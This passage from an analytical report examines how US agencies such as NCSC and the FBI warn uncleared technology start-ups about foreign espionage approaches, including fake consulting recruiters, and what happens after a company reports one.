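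*JAV žvalgyba*, an article on the Lithuanian news site Delfi, describes a bulletin that NCSC, the FBI and several Defense Department agencies published after acts of sabotage in Europe that officials blamed on Russia. The agencies advised companies, especially those that support Ukraine, to train staff regularly, stress the importance of reporting suspicious activity, hold practice drills with local partners and take care over what employees post online.

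### An open channel, without a contact-reporting rule

NCSC's main guidance for technology companies recommends giving staff a way to raise any security concern without fear of blame. A contact-reporting rule would go further by specifying which contacts staff should report, to whom and how soon.

The university bulletin comes closer to a rule because it describes the contacts and tells institutions to set up procedures. But NCSC asks only for reports of suspicious contacts, not of every meeting with a foreigner, and it sets no deadline. It also stresses that its concern is with China's government, Communist Party and intelligence services, not with Chinese people or Chinese Americans, whom it describes as frequent victims.

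Suppose the South Korean consulting firm had written to a university semiconductor researcher and an engineer at an uncleared chip start-up. The researcher could find this case in NCSC's bulletin, recognise the offer and choose among several offices to call. If the engineer's company had followed the main Secure Innovation advice, she would know that she could raise concerns without blame, but she would have to realise for herself that an offer of $300 an hour from an unnamed client was worth raising. Her company would then have to find the FBI on its own.

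Part of the difference may come from how universities are funded. Many rely on federal research money and have to disclose foreign support. NCSC describes three universities that paid between roughly $300,000 and $700,000 in 2024 over undisclosed foreign funding of their researchers. Institutions facing that risk often have a research security office, which can also take reports of unusual approaches. Most start-ups have no one in that role to run a detailed procedure.

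NCSC has good reasons to ask less of companies. It cannot compel them, and a founder given a long list of demands may ignore all of it. An open reporting channel costs almost nothing and does not single out foreign-born colleagues. It may also bring in reports that a narrow rule would miss, since staff don't have to decide whether their worry fits a definition.

Like any rule that covers only suspicious contacts, this one can miss a competent approach, because the target has no reason for concern. A rule partly corrects for this when it specifies which kinds of contact to report instead of relying on the employee's suspicion. For example, an engineer told to report every offer of payment to discuss the company's products will also report the polite ones.

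The case for more specific advice looks stronger, because NCSC has already written it. The warning signs in *Safeguarding Academia* and the FBI contact details would suit a start-up with few changes and fill about a page. A company could still choose a voluntary reporting channel, but staff would know what to look for and managers would know whom to call. The objection about burdening small firms applies much more to compulsory forms and deadlines than to a page of examples.

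### Investors and non-traditional collectors

The July 2024 bulletin, *Safeguarding Our Innovation*, concerns approaches to founders rather than staff. ITPro's *'Foreign threat actors' are targeting US tech startups to steal IP* reports that NCSC issued it with the Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technology and special units in the Air Force and Navy. The bulletin describes foreign investors who ask for proprietary data under the guise of due diligence, then use it to compete with the start-up. Some route their money through intermediaries in other countries, or take minority and limited-partner stakes, to avoid review by the government committee on foreign investment.

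A start-up can also lose government business over such an investor, because the US may deny contracts or funding to a company it considers open to foreign influence. NCSC cited Chinese venture capital's focus on emerging technologies such as AI, and IDG Capital, a China-based firm with investments in more than 1,600 companies. The Defense Department added IDG to its list of Chinese military companies in January 2024.

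A rule for employees does little about this kind of approach, because the founder talks to investors and decides what to show them. In one example from the British booklet, a UK engineering company accepted a takeover offer from an overseas investor and signed agreements to provide training and reveal technology in return for part of the sale price. Two years later the investor had still not completed the deal, and the company had lost its licence to make military equipment for Western powers because of its links with the investor. No employee hid anything from management. To catch such a case early, the founders would have to check the investor or consult the government before handing over the technology.

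Military investigators offer companies help with foreign spying, but some executives say that help is often one-sided, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage*. Founders who expect to hear nothing back have less reason to take the time to file a report.

ODNI's April 2026 bulletin covers both people already inside American companies and universities and those who approach them. Non-traditional collectors may be US citizens, and some do not know they are helping a government. China and Iran may reward or pressure their citizens abroad to report on research or identify leading American experts. Russia uses nationals of other countries to evade sanctions.

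An unwitting collector is hard to spot because they have no cover story to see through. A visiting researcher who asks detailed questions out of curiosity and later discusses the answers with a state laboratory at home behaves like any other visiting researcher.

In the bulletin, ODNI also says the risk is greatest with people from countries whose goals run against American interests. But it adds that collectors can be US citizens, and one of its cases involves a dual citizen of the United States and China. A company would have to settle this tension for itself.

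ODNI's three cases suggest how much contact reporting could help. The dual citizen, an engineer at a company that developed military technology, pleaded guilty in 2025 to stealing trade secrets. He had moved thousands of files to personal devices and applied to Chinese talent programmes, which recruit experts from abroad. Because he approached the programmes himself, there was no outsider for a colleague to report. A check on large file transfers would have been more likely to catch him.

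In the second case, two Russian nationals bought aviation parts in the United States and falsely claimed the parts were for countries such as Turkey. The people most likely to notice were sales and shipping staff, who would probably not think of a customer's order as a foreign contact. NCSC's open channel works better in this case than a rule written for engineers, provided the sales staff know they can use it.

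The third case is the most relevant to contact reporting. A professor at China's Harbin Engineering University, who also lectured in the United States, set up an American business, recruited insiders at a US technology company and created a joint venture to move restricted marine technology to China. A court found him guilty in 2020. Recruiting insiders requires approaching people, so the chance of catching him early would have depended on whether anyone he approached refused and told the company.

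### What has changed since the Senate's 2022 assessment

Most of these publications came out after September 2022, when the Senate Intelligence Committee found that NCSC lacked a clear mission, authority and resources. The later ones include all 14 bulletins on NCSC's list and the American edition of Secure Innovation. The committee was concerned that foreign services now target companies, universities and laboratories as well as the agencies that counterintelligence originally protected. NCSC now offers advice written specifically for start-ups, their investors and universities.

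NCSC still has no power over companies, so the publications only partly address the complaint about outreach. NCSC has more to tell companies than it had in 2022, but its bulletin page does not give the number of companies on its mailing list, and the bulletin will have little effect if few founders receive it.

The list has five bulletins from 2023, four from 2024, three from 2025 and two from the first four months of 2026. These numbers are too small to show that the cuts at ODNI caused the fall between 2023 and 2025, and the fall from 2023 to 2024 came before the cuts began. The bulletins also vary in length. *Safeguarding Academia* is a small handbook and probably took more work than several of the shorter ones.

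ODNI has also moved its older web pages to an archive. The archived copy of NCSC's Secure Innovation page opens with a notice that the site is no longer updated and some links may not work. The centre's current site still listed the whole set in September 2026, so NCSC has not withdrawn the advice, but a founder who finds the archived copy first may reasonably think it has.

One of the most relevant recent warnings about approaches to individuals came from agencies other than NCSC. In June 2026 the FBI and the security services of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand warned that Chinese military intelligence officers were posing as online recruiters and consultants for fake companies outside China. MI5's *Five Eyes Joint Bulletin* (2026) does not list NCSC among the five agencies behind the warning. It was aimed at people with classified or privileged information, who can include researchers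 at companies with no clearance.

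## How the FBI briefs companies and what it asks of them

The FBI has several ways of reaching businesses, but they serve large companies and security professionals much better than start-ups. A start-up founder generally hears from the FBI only after calling it or after an agent decides to visit. In 2026 the FBI publicly asked people who receive suspicious offers to call a field office, but it did not ask companies to adopt a contact-reporting rule.

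### Field offices, notices and membership groups

Most contact with companies happens through the FBI's 56 field offices. Each has a counterintelligence task force that is meant to build ties with local businesses, according to an episode of the FBI's podcast *Inside the FBI*. Joshua Obstfeld, the Counterintelligence and Espionage Division's senior executive for external engagement, invites listeners who think they should have a relationship with the bureau to get in touch. He says the FBI wants to prevent thefts rather than "come in after the fact".

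According to the podcast, a company that wants a relationship with the FBI should phone its nearest field office, while anyone with specific information about a threat, including one to a private company's intellectual property, should use the national telephone line or the tip website. Obstfeld also promises that the FBI will do its utmost to protect the identity of people who talk to it.

At headquarters, the Office of Private Sector coordinates the FBI's dealings with business and sends notices to whole industries. In April 2019 it worked with the Washington field office on a notice to the information technology sector about foreign intelligence services that used social media to find and recruit people. The FBI (2019) marked it for limited disclosure, so recipients could share it within their professional community but not publish it. The Los Angeles chapter of InfraGard, an FBI membership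 group, has a copy on its website. The notice went to the technology sector but was about people with security clearances, including private-sector employees who support the government.

In another notice, which a security group for water utilities circulated, the FBI asks clearance holders to report headhunters who seek consultants for foreign governments or think tanks. It also asks them to report former colleagues whose clearances have lapsed and who try to draw information out of them. Readers can call the public telephone line or a field office's private sector coordinator, who deals with local companies.

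The Domestic Security Alliance Council, which the FBI set up in 2005, brings the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security together with the security chiefs of large American companies. Members receive threat reports and can talk to officials and to their counterparts at other companies. A 15-person start-up is too small to join.

InfraGard is open to many more people. It began in the FBI's Cleveland office in 1996. The FBI vets applicants, who join as individuals through local chapters. Many members work in critical infrastructure, such as energy, banking and telecommunications. An engineer at an uncleared firm can apply, but has to know that the group exists and see a reason to join. In December 2022 a hacker who had joined by posing as a chief executive offered members' contact details for sale. Press reports put the membership at more than 80,000. That figure covers individuals, so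 it doesn't show how many technology firms have a member.

In July 2015 the FBI said it had given more than 1,300 in-person briefings on economic espionage to companies and industry leaders over the previous year. That averages about 23 per field office, or roughly one every two weeks. The FBI does not appear to publish a regular count, or to say how many briefings go to companies without clearances. It may also have fewer agents available for visits now, since The Bulwark's *The FBI Spent a Generation Relearning How to Catch Spies* reports that the bureau reassigned nearly a quarter of all agents to immigration enforcement.

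### Training films

Agents used the film *The Company Man* in the 2015 briefings. It dramatises a Chinese attempt to buy an American glass-insulation maker's secrets through an employee. The story suits commercial companies because it involves business secrets and a target who does not work for the government.

The FBI's next well-known film, *The Nevernight Connection*, moved back towards government secrets. The FBI made it with NCSC and released it in September 2020. NCSC (2020) said the film would raise awareness of fake social media profiles among people in government, business and universities. The main character, however, is a former US intelligence official whom a foreign service contacts through a fake profile on a professional networking site, according to NCSC's *Intelligence Threats & Social Media Deception*. The plot draws on the case of Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer whom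 a Chinese recruiter contacted on LinkedIn in 2017. In 2019 a court sentenced him to 20 years in prison for passing on defence secrets.

A software engineer could learn from the film how a flattering message turns into a paid relationship. But the turning point in Mallory's case was a request for classified material, and an engineer without a security clearance will never get that request. The equivalent turning point for her is a question about her employer's product.

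### Closed briefings and the Stanford meeting

Films and notices can't include classified evidence, so officials have also briefed executives privately. In May 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that since the previous October, US intelligence chiefs had been giving technology companies, venture capital investors and universities classified briefings on the risk of doing business with China. Dan Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, led the briefings with officials from the FBI and NCSC.

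The government can give an executive without a clearance access to classified information for a single briefing, which may persuade someone who has dismissed public warnings as vague. The executive can't, however, repeat the classified details to the engineers whom foreign services are most likely to approach. A classified briefing can therefore change a company's policy on investors or travel, but staff still need an unclassified version that tells them what to look for.

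In October 2023 the FBI instead held a public event at Stanford University, where Christopher Wray hosted the heads of the other Five Eyes domestic security services. It was the first joint public appearance by all five. According to *Sa u kushton spiunazhi gjigantëve të teknologjisë?*, an article on the Albanian news site Albeu, the audience included government officials, investors and technology executives. The five warned companies that authoritarian states were determined to steal their innovations. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, told them that geopolitics affected anyone working at the forefront of technology, even if they were not interested in it.

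The meeting, which led to the Secure Innovation guidance, reached the people who could introduce a reporting rule, but they mainly heard that the threat existed. Glenn Chafetz, a former CIA officer who now runs a research institute on state-sponsored espionage, still often tells technology companies that they are playing a new game and don't know the rules, according to Albeu.

### Defensive briefings

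A defensive briefing is more useful to a company than a general warning, but the government decides whether to give one and may stay silent even when it has concerns.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he had never received a defensive briefing about Alice Huang, a former executive at Nvidia customer Megaspeed. He has acknowledged an affair with her. IBTimes UK's *Jensen Huang Says US Never Briefed Him on Alleged Chinese Spy* reports that Senator Jack Reed thought the government should have warned him whether or not she turned out to be an intelligence asset. Jensen Huang said he did not believe she was one.

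CBS News' *Chinese intel may have surveilled Alice Huang amid affair with Nvidia CEO* reports that US intelligence agencies knew she had been in contact with an officer of China's Ministry of State Security since at least spring 2025. In spring 2026 Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State and National Security Adviser, drafted a classified memo on the matter for senior officials. Intelligence officials later told congressional staff they had no indication that the ministry had tasked her with collecting information on Jensen Huang, or that she had passed it anything of significant value. China denies that she is a spy.

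If Huang's account is right, a concern serious enough for a memo to the Vice President did not lead to a warning for the person it was about. The FBI may have held back because the intelligence included intercepted communications, which a warning might have exposed, or because it was already investigating whether Megaspeed had broken export controls. Neither explanation is confirmed. The case shows that a company can't take the FBI's silence as a sign that nobody is targeting its staff.

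### What the FBI asked for in 2026

The FBI made its most specific recent request in a video interview with Roman Rozhavsky, the assistant director who runs its Counterintelligence and Espionage Division. It released the interview on 23 March 2026 (FBI, 2026).

The fullest published account of what Rozhavsky said is Citizen Portal's *FBI official warns of AI-enabled 'virtual recruitment' that targets cleared workers* (2026). The site produced this summary with AI and misspelled his name, so its quotations may not be exact. The law firm Steptoe's summary of the interview describes the same tactics, so the general account is more reliable than any single quotation.

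Rozhavsky described what the FBI calls virtual recruitment. Foreign intelligence officers set up a consulting company on a social platform or job site and ask someone to write a white paper, a short report on a technical or policy subject. The first topic is harmless, often geopolitical, and the fee is a few hundred or a few thousand dollars. Once the writer is used to the work and the money, the officers ask for classified information or trade secrets. AI helps them make the company look professional, automate the conversation, and avoid the clumsy English that once gave such approaches away.

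According to Citizen Portal, he told people in sensitive government or private-sector jobs to treat an unsolicited offer of consulting work or an unsolicited request for a white paper as a possible recruitment attempt. He advised companies and individuals with concerns to contact their local FBI field office, and said the FBI was willing to meet local companies and take leads from them.

According to Steptoe, Rozhavsky also raised remote workers with false identities, who often rely on accomplices in the United States to supply computers or network connections. A rule about outside contacts would not catch these workers, because they already work for the company.

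Rozhavsky doesn't ask companies to write an internal reporting rule in either summary. The law firm Steptoe advises companies to train staff to report suspicious consulting requests, decide who inside the company handles them, and settle when to call the police or FBI, but these are its own recommendations to clients, not part of the FBI's request. The podcast contains no request for an internal rule either, though it describes the FBI helping companies with education and with planning their response to threats.

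NTD's *FBI Warns Government Workers of Fake Job Offers From Chinese Intelligence Agencies* (2025) quotes an alert from the FBI's Atlanta field office that told people to report suspicious requests for information to the FBI. A notice about federal workers by NCSC (2025) likewise listed the FBI's field offices, tip website and telephone number.

In earlier guidance, issued after a compromise of federal personnel records, the FBI told government staff who thought someone was targeting them to notify a supervisor or security officer, their local FBI field office, or both. Canada's security service, CSIS, still directs people to their employer first. Its release on the June 2026 recruitment warning, *Professional networking sites and online job platforms* (2026), encourages possible targets to report to their organisation's corporate security office.

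An engineer who reports a foreign contact to her employer allows it to warn her colleagues, and one who reports it to the FBI allows the bureau to compare it with reports from other companies. The Canadian advice assumes that the employer has a security office, which a start-up often lacks, while anyone with a telephone can follow the FBI's advice. A company that wants both benefits has to write its own rule that tells staff to report internally and names the person who will call the FBI field office.

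### Do most white-paper requests come from spies?

Rozhavsky is also quoted as saying that someone who reaches out to ask for a white paper or consulting work is "usually a foreign intelligence officer or one of their agents". If that were literally true, an engineer would have to treat most such requests as espionage attempts.

Requests like these are common in legitimate business. Companies commission white papers for marketing, and the Defense Department often asks firms for white papers before inviting full research proposals. GLG, one of the largest expert networks, says it has about a million experts. Nobody appears to publish a count of unsolicited requests, so the share that comes from spies can't be calculated directly.

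DCSA's figures for cleared firms allow a rough check on whether spies sent most of the requests. Attempts to exploit experts made up 28% of about 2,900 incidents in fiscal 2025, or roughly 800. If cleared staff reported only a tenth of the real attempts, there were about 8,000. Spies would then have sent most of the requests only if the 13,000 cleared facilities received fewer than 8,000 ordinary ones that year, an average of less than one each. A large aerospace company probably gets more than one a year at a single site.

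Even this calculation favours the claim, because not every incident in DCSA's category was a consulting offer or had a known link to an intelligence service. DCSA also set aside most of the reports it received, although cleared staff had already judged those approaches suspicious. Some of the approaches it set aside may have been real attempts, but the result is hard to reconcile with "usually".

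Rozhavsky's job may explain the overstatement. The FBI investigates cases in which a white paper turned out to be a recruitment tool, and sees few of the ordinary business requests. Even if spies often ask for white papers, it doesn't follow that most people who ask for them are spies.

The details of an offer matter a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose engineers receive 20,000 unsolicited offers of paid writing or consulting in a year, 200 of them from foreign intelligence services. An offer picked at random then has a 1% chance of coming from a spy. Now suppose that 80% of the spies' offers, but only 2% of the ordinary ones, come from a firm that won't name its client and wants to move the conversation to an encrypted app. That makes 160 offers from spies and 396 ordinary ones, so an offer with those features has about a 29% chance of coming from a spy. At the same rates, most offers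 with those features would come from spies only if spies sent more than one offer for every 40 ordinary ones.

The claim is more plausible for someone whose online profile mentions a security clearance and who hears from an unknown firm with an unnamed client. Rozhavsky may have meant only such people, and an AI summary could have dropped the qualification. The advice is cautious and probably sensible for them, since a phone call takes little effort. It could backfire if given to all technology workers, because an engineer who reports five offers and learns that all five came from real consultancies may not report the sixth.

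A rule that covers every offer of payment to discuss the company's products avoids this problem because it applies whether or not the sender is a spy.

### The June 2026 warning on online recruitment

On 3 June 2026 the FBI and its four Five Eyes partners published *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, the bulletin about Chinese military intelligence officers who pose as recruiters. It shows a weakness in Rozhavsky's focus on unsolicited offers. The officers used to contact targets directly on LinkedIn, but they increasingly post job adverts and wait for applicants, according to The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*. Someone who answers an advert has started the conversation, so the officer's later request for a report doesn't seem unsolicited.

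The recruiters rank résumés by how likely each applicant is to have access to sensitive information. In a video interview, they ask about government contacts or, for serving military personnel, their roles and their units' activities. The applicant then writes a trial report on a subject of strategic interest to China. If it is good enough, the recruiters say the client wants more privileged material, and usually move the conversation to an encrypted messaging app. They pay a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report, with more for sensitive information.

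NDTV's *Chinese Spies Posing As HRs On LinkedIn To Recruit Assets* adds that the money comes through services such as PayPal, Wise and Zelle or in cryptocurrency, often from the account of someone the writer has never met. Payment from a stranger's account is one of the more useful warning signs, because a genuine consultancy can normally pay from its own. The five agencies say some people who took part have already faced prosecution or lost their jobs or clearances. The bulletin refers readers to British guidance, *Applicant Beware*, for advice on spotting false recruiters.

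The bulletin mainly concerns people with access to government information. The adverts are typically for foreign-policy and defence analysts. The *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin* release from New Zealand's security service, NZSIS, describes clearance holders, military personnel and others with sensitive government information as particularly at risk. IBTimes UK's *Five Eyes Issues Urgent Chinese Espionage Warning as Spies Target Officials* also includes advanced technology among the fields whose workers the recruiters are most likely to contact. The recruiters still want military, political and economic intelligence, so a researcher who designs batteries is at most a secondary target.

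The method would work just as well on that researcher. A battery company's rivals could advertise for a "materials analyst", ask applicants about their current projects in the interview and pay for a trial report. Employees are especially unlikely to report this kind of approach, because they would have to tell their employer that they had applied for another job. A company that wants to hear about these approaches has to promise not to penalize employees for applying elsewhere, or else direct them to the FBI.

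China's foreign ministry called the allegations fabricated and slanderous.

### The seizure of 13 websites

A week after the bulletin, on 10 June, US authorities seized 13 internet domains that belonged to fake consulting companies. The Justice Department said that suspected Chinese agents had been creating the sites since November 2023. The sites' operators have denied that any foreign government was involved. The department's account is based on an affidavit supporting the seizure warrants and has not been tested at trial.

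The sites had names such as Centrik Global Consulting and Pulse Wave Global. Their operators advertised jobs such as "Senior Analyst" and "International Affairs Consultant" on several hiring platforms, used stolen identities and AI-generated photographs, and had recruits sign contracts and confidentiality agreements to make the work look legitimate. They paid recruits relatively large sums for reports and pressed them for "insider" information.

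The confidentiality agreements could also discourage reporting, because a recruit who has signed one may think she can't tell her employer about the work. But such an agreement doesn't bar anyone from reporting a suspected crime to the FBI.

The operators were looking for current and former clearance holders and other Americans with access to sensitive government information. The alleged crimes include bribery of current and former public officials, identity theft and international money laundering. The announcement contains no allegation that the operators sought a company's trade secrets. But some of their adverts appeared on Wellfound, a job site for start-ups, so people at uncleared technology firms could have seen them while looking for work.

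The Justice Department asked anyone with information about the sites to contact the FBI by phone or through its tip website, and the head of the FBI's Norfolk office asked the same of anyone who receives a suspicious job offer. The FBI also put warning notices on the seized sites. These may reach some people who had already dealt with the fake companies, but the operators can register a new domain in minutes, and a recruit who has moved to an encrypted app has no need to visit the old site.

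Some foreign spies make no offer to the employees they target. In November 2026 prosecutors announced charges against Igor D'iu, a Russian national accused of spying on employees of a Palo Alto technology and defence company that assists Ukraine. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian spy stalked, photographed Silicon Valley tech defense company workers, feds say* (2026), his handlers allegedly told him to visit a coffee shop near the office, identify employees and photograph their laptop screens. He also allegedly searched for the home addresses of several employees, including a senior executive. These employees would have had no consulting offer to report, but a colleague might have noticed the same stranger pointing a phone at people's screens.

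## What happens after an uncleared company reports an approach

US agencies publish plenty of advice on how to spot a suspicious offer and whom to call, but much less on what happens after the call. This section uses an invented case to illustrate the steps. An engineer trains language models at a 30-person AI start-up with no security clearance. A man who says he works for a consultancy in Singapore messages her on LinkedIn and offers $1,200 for a ten-page paper on current training methods. Steps credited to an agency or an official come from published guidance or interviews, and the rest are illustrative.

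### From the engineer to her employer

Nothing in the message is improper. ClearanceJobs' *The Rise of the Fake Security Clearance Consultant* (2026) describes a harmless consulting job as a common first approach. Outlook India's *The Spies In Your LinkedIn Inbox* reports that the first assignments from the fake firms whose websites the FBI seized could be based on public material. The engineer could write her whole paper from published research, so she may never get a request that she obviously has to refuse.

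The woman in the illustration hesitates because she can't find anyone who has ever worked for the consultancy. The four steps in the FBI's *Think Before You Link*, a leaflet on fake online profiles, are to recognise the profile, realise the threat, report it and remove the person from one's network. Before removing the man who contacted her, she should save what she has. She records the details that cleared employees must report, along with the fee and the proposed method of payment, and takes screenshots. NCSC's *Online Targeting of Current & Former U.S. Government Employees* (2025) also recommends reporting such approaches to the social media platform, but the platform may then delete the profile, leaving her with only the screenshots.

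The FBI leaflet tells readers to report to "your security officer", and the Canadian edition of the Five Eyes' *Safeguarding Our Secrets* names a corporate security office. The start-up has neither, so the engineer tells the person who seems the closest fit, the head of operations, who also runs payroll and deals with the landlord.

She could have used the FBI's tip website without telling anyone at work. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people from liability under trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official solely to report or investigate a suspected crime, so her duty to guard her employer's methods need not have stopped her. However, her employer would not have learned that someone was approaching its staff.

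### From the employer to the FBI

The head of operations first asks the rest of the staff whether they have heard from the consultancy. One colleague has deleted a message from it. Another was paid $800 to write a short paper for it in the spring, but he says nothing because his contract requires permission for outside work.

The manager now has to decide whether two odd messages justify a call to the FBI. Roman Rozhavsky, then an acting section chief in the Counterintelligence Division and now its head, told Baker (2021), in *FBI Encounters*, that the bureau wants to hear from companies "even on suspicions". He said agents still have to follow the rules on opening investigations, but a suspicion is often enough for them to work on preventing a threat. In its notice about government employees, NCSC sets a similarly low bar, asking employers to contact the nearest FBI office if they believe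 someone has targeted their staff.

A start-up manager who searches for help might find the FBI's *Checklist for Reporting an Economic Espionage or Theft of Trade Secrets Offense*. Because the title refers to an offence and nobody has stolen anything from his company yet, he could reasonably conclude that he has nothing to report.

Rozhavsky illustrated the harm of delayed reporting with the case of Shan Shi, whose network stole valuable trade secrets and sold them to a Chinese company. FBI agents in Houston worked on the case for years. Rozhavsky said it was "possible" that an earlier report of suspicious behaviour would have prevented some of the loss. The claim is modest, even though he wants more reports, and it concerns a theft already under way.

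Philip Frigm, then a section chief in the FBI's Cyber Division, advised companies to bring a lawyer to the first meeting. A lawyer would know whether privacy law prevents a manager from agreeing to hand over certain data. To follow this advice, a start-up would have to pay outside counsel, even over two LinkedIn messages. In the illustration, the manager calls the field office without a lawyer and offers only the engineer's screenshots, which she is happy to share.

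Companies have used this route and got faster results than the start-up can expect. In the 2020 Tesla malware case, the employee told the company, which told the FBI, according to Infosec Institute's *Insider threat report*. The Russian man who made the offer had raised it from $500,000 to $1 million. He pleaded guilty the following March, and prosecutors never alleged that he had ties to the Kremlin, according to Associated Press' *Russian man pleads guilty to ransomware plot against Tesla* (2021).

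On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device in an executive conference room. The company says it identified the employee who had planted it and referred the matter to the FBI, which arrested him the following week, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley* notes that prosecutors have charged him under a federal recording law, not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. His lawyer calls the allegations out of character.

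Tesla could report an explicit criminal offer to the FBI, and OpenAI could give it a device and a suspect. The start-up has only a polite message from someone who is probably abroad and may not be using his own name.

### What the FBI may do next

The two officials gave Baker a reassuring account of the early stages. Whoever takes the call at the FBI should pass it to the right agents, and the company should deal with the same agents from then on. One agent in an ordinary suit may visit, or meet someone from the company over coffee. Agents can often collect any evidence they need remotely. When they work on site, they do so quietly, partly to avoid alerting a suspect.

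The FBI then has several options and can take more than one.

| Possible step | Basis | What the start-up would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Record the report and wait | Illustration | Nothing |
| Interview the engineer | FBI officials' account in Baker | A phone call or a discreet visit |
| Compare the consultancy with other companies' reports | Illustration | Nothing, unless agents return with questions |
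| Warn other people | FBI practice, as in the June 2026 bulletin | A public notice, possibly much later |
| Give a defensive briefing | FBI practice, at its own discretion | A private warning |
| Open an investigation | FBI officials' account in Baker | More conversations with fewer people, or nothing |

The engineer's message proves very little by itself, so it is probably most useful when compared with other companies' reports. Foreign collectors benefit in the same way, since dozens of dull reports from different people can add up to a detailed picture.

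In the illustration, an agent phones nine days later, asks for the screenshots and the payment details the man proposed, thanks the engineer and does not call again.

### Where reports stop

Many companies never report an approach. Randy Trzeciak, who directed the National Insider Threat Center at Carnegie Mellon University, told Baker that companies handle about three in four malicious insider incidents internally, without legal action or the police. His estimate covers harm by a company's own people, and companies may report approaches from outsiders even less often because nothing has been stolen.

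The start-up's report could easily have stalled earlier. If the head of operations had been on holiday, the engineer might have mentioned the offer to her team leader, who would have had no particular reason to ask the other staff about it. Naming someone to receive such reports would prevent this.

The colleague who took the $800 kept quiet because he feared blame, but he knows more than anyone else at the company, having seen the consultancy's instructions, its follow-up questions and the account that paid him. NCSC advises employers to respond to staff concerns with patience and empathy, but the Five Eyes bulletin's warning about lost jobs and prosecutions may make someone who has already accepted an offer less willing to admit it. The company could promise not to punish staff who promptly disclose undeclared outside work, but it couldn't make any promise on the FBI's behalf.

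NCSC advises federal employees to get permission for all outside work, including one-off jobs, and to have a security officer review the offer. A start-up with the same rule would learn of the consultancy even if the engineer thought it was genuine, because she could ask for permission without accusing anyone. State law may limit a private employer's power to restrict what staff do in their own time.

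Staff may also doubt that the information matters. NCSC tells employers to make clear which information is sensitive and to leave no "gray areas", which is hard for an AI developer. Researchers have published many training methods, and an engineer can discuss any of them without revealing a secret. But knowing which ones her company uses, and which it tried and dropped, could save a competitor months of work. She could reveal this in a paper that cites only public sources.

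### What the FBI promises about confidentiality

Trzeciak also said companies keep quiet because they fear that they might accuse the wrong person and be liable, that an investigation will disrupt the business, that they can't prove anything, and that customers and competitors will find out. In 2015 the FBI acknowledged that companies also fear their trade secrets might come out in court.

OODA Loop's *Protecting Against Economic Espionage* (2015) reproduces the FBI's assurances to companies. The FBI said it would do all it could to minimise disruption and safeguard privacy and data, and would seek protective orders for trade secrets "whenever possible". It qualified the last promise because judges decide whether to grant such orders. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 helps a little, because it bars a federal court in a trade-secret prosecution from ordering disclosure of a claimed secret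 until the owner has had a chance to object under seal.

The start-up has little reason to worry about this. The man on LinkedIn is unlikely to be taken to court, and the engineer can describe the man's offer without describing the company's methods.

The FBI can promise less about publicity. Prosecutors left the company's name out of their announcement in the Tesla case, according to SFist's *Tesla Successfully Thwarts Attack Via Russian Ransomware* (2020), and out of the complaint in the OpenAI case. Both names still became public within days, and OpenAI confirmed that it was the company involved. Neither company seems to have suffered much from being known for catching the suspect, though a small company raising money might worry more.

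The assurances about disruption come from the FBI. Baker quotes two FBI officials and Trzeciak, but no company that has been through an investigation. An executive who wants to know what an investigation is like would learn more from another executive whose company has had one.

The FBI's immigration work may also discourage some employees from reporting approaches. AI companies employ many people on visas, and an engineer whose visa is up for renewal may not want to contact the FBI, even if she has nothing to hide.

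### Why the company may hear nothing back

A company may get no answer even if its report reaches the right agent. The FBI may know who is behind the consultancy only from an intercepted message or a human source, and the start-up's managers have no clearance to hear about either. Agents also have reason to keep quiet if an investigation is open. Frigm told Baker that agents have to avoid tipping off a suspect who works inside a company, and the same caution applies to a consultancy that may have paid one of the company's employees.

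The FBI may also have checked the consultancy and found that it was genuine, or nobody may have looked at the report. The head of operations can't tell which of these happened, so he doesn't know whether to relax, and he has learned nothing that would help him judge the next offer.

People who expose these networks publicly may also see little response. Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, identified more than 100 web domains, many of which resembled the fake consulting sites that the FBI later seized. He published his findings in November 2025, but most of the domains stayed online for months, according to 24 Chasa's *Китайски шпиони използват фалшиви обяви за работа*, a Bulgarian account of a CNN investigation. Lesser said the June 2026 seizure of 13 sites was necessary but not sufficient, and that the government should act faster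 when someone flags such domains. An FBI spokesperson told CNN that the bureau was still investigating and that some of its measures might not be visible to the public.

That may be true, since agents sometimes have good reason to leave a suspect website running and watch who uses it. But an outsider can't check, and the reply would be the same if nobody had acted. Someone who reported the earliest of the 13 sites when it appeared in November 2023 would have waited about two and a half years for a visible result.

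Agencies could address part of the complaint about one-sided help that DiMolfetta reported, and do so without revealing secrets. An agent could confirm that someone had read the report, say whether the details were useful, and send the company any relevant public warning. Within the company, the head of operations can tell the engineer that he called the FBI, that a colleague had received the same message, and that he has warned everyone else. She then knows that her report had an effect, even if the FBI never calls again.

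### Who is there to answer

A reply also depends on how many people the FBI has to read the reports. Five unnamed people told NPR that many field offices had filled only 50% to 60% of their counterintelligence posts. The FBI called this false and pointed to its task forces of more than 1,500 people.

NPR's sources blamed the staff losses on priorities set under Director Kash Patel, and did not describe an order to cut counterintelligence. They said heads of field offices had not refilled emptied posts. Patel also sent analysts from headquarters to the field, where many ended up working on violent crime and gangs. The sources said the loss of analysts had made it harder to start investigations and to interpret evidence in open ones. This would most affect reports like the engineer's, which mean little until an analyst compares them.

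Two people told NPR that the FBI had lost more than 1,500 special agents since January 2025 and had over 650 fewer than it did then. If so, recruits have replaced a little over half of those who left, but NPR's sources said that new agents generally go to violent crime or immigration and that counterintelligence takes a long time to learn.

If the sources are right, a squad at 50% to 60% strength with its old workload has 1.7 to 2 times as much work per person. Agents would sensibly put a case involving a cleared contractor or a known intelligence officer ahead of two messages to a 30-person start-up. The company might wait months or never hear back. Former agents also told The Bulwark that specialists on China, Russia and Iran were taking turns on immigration cases, so the company might lose touch with an agent it knew.

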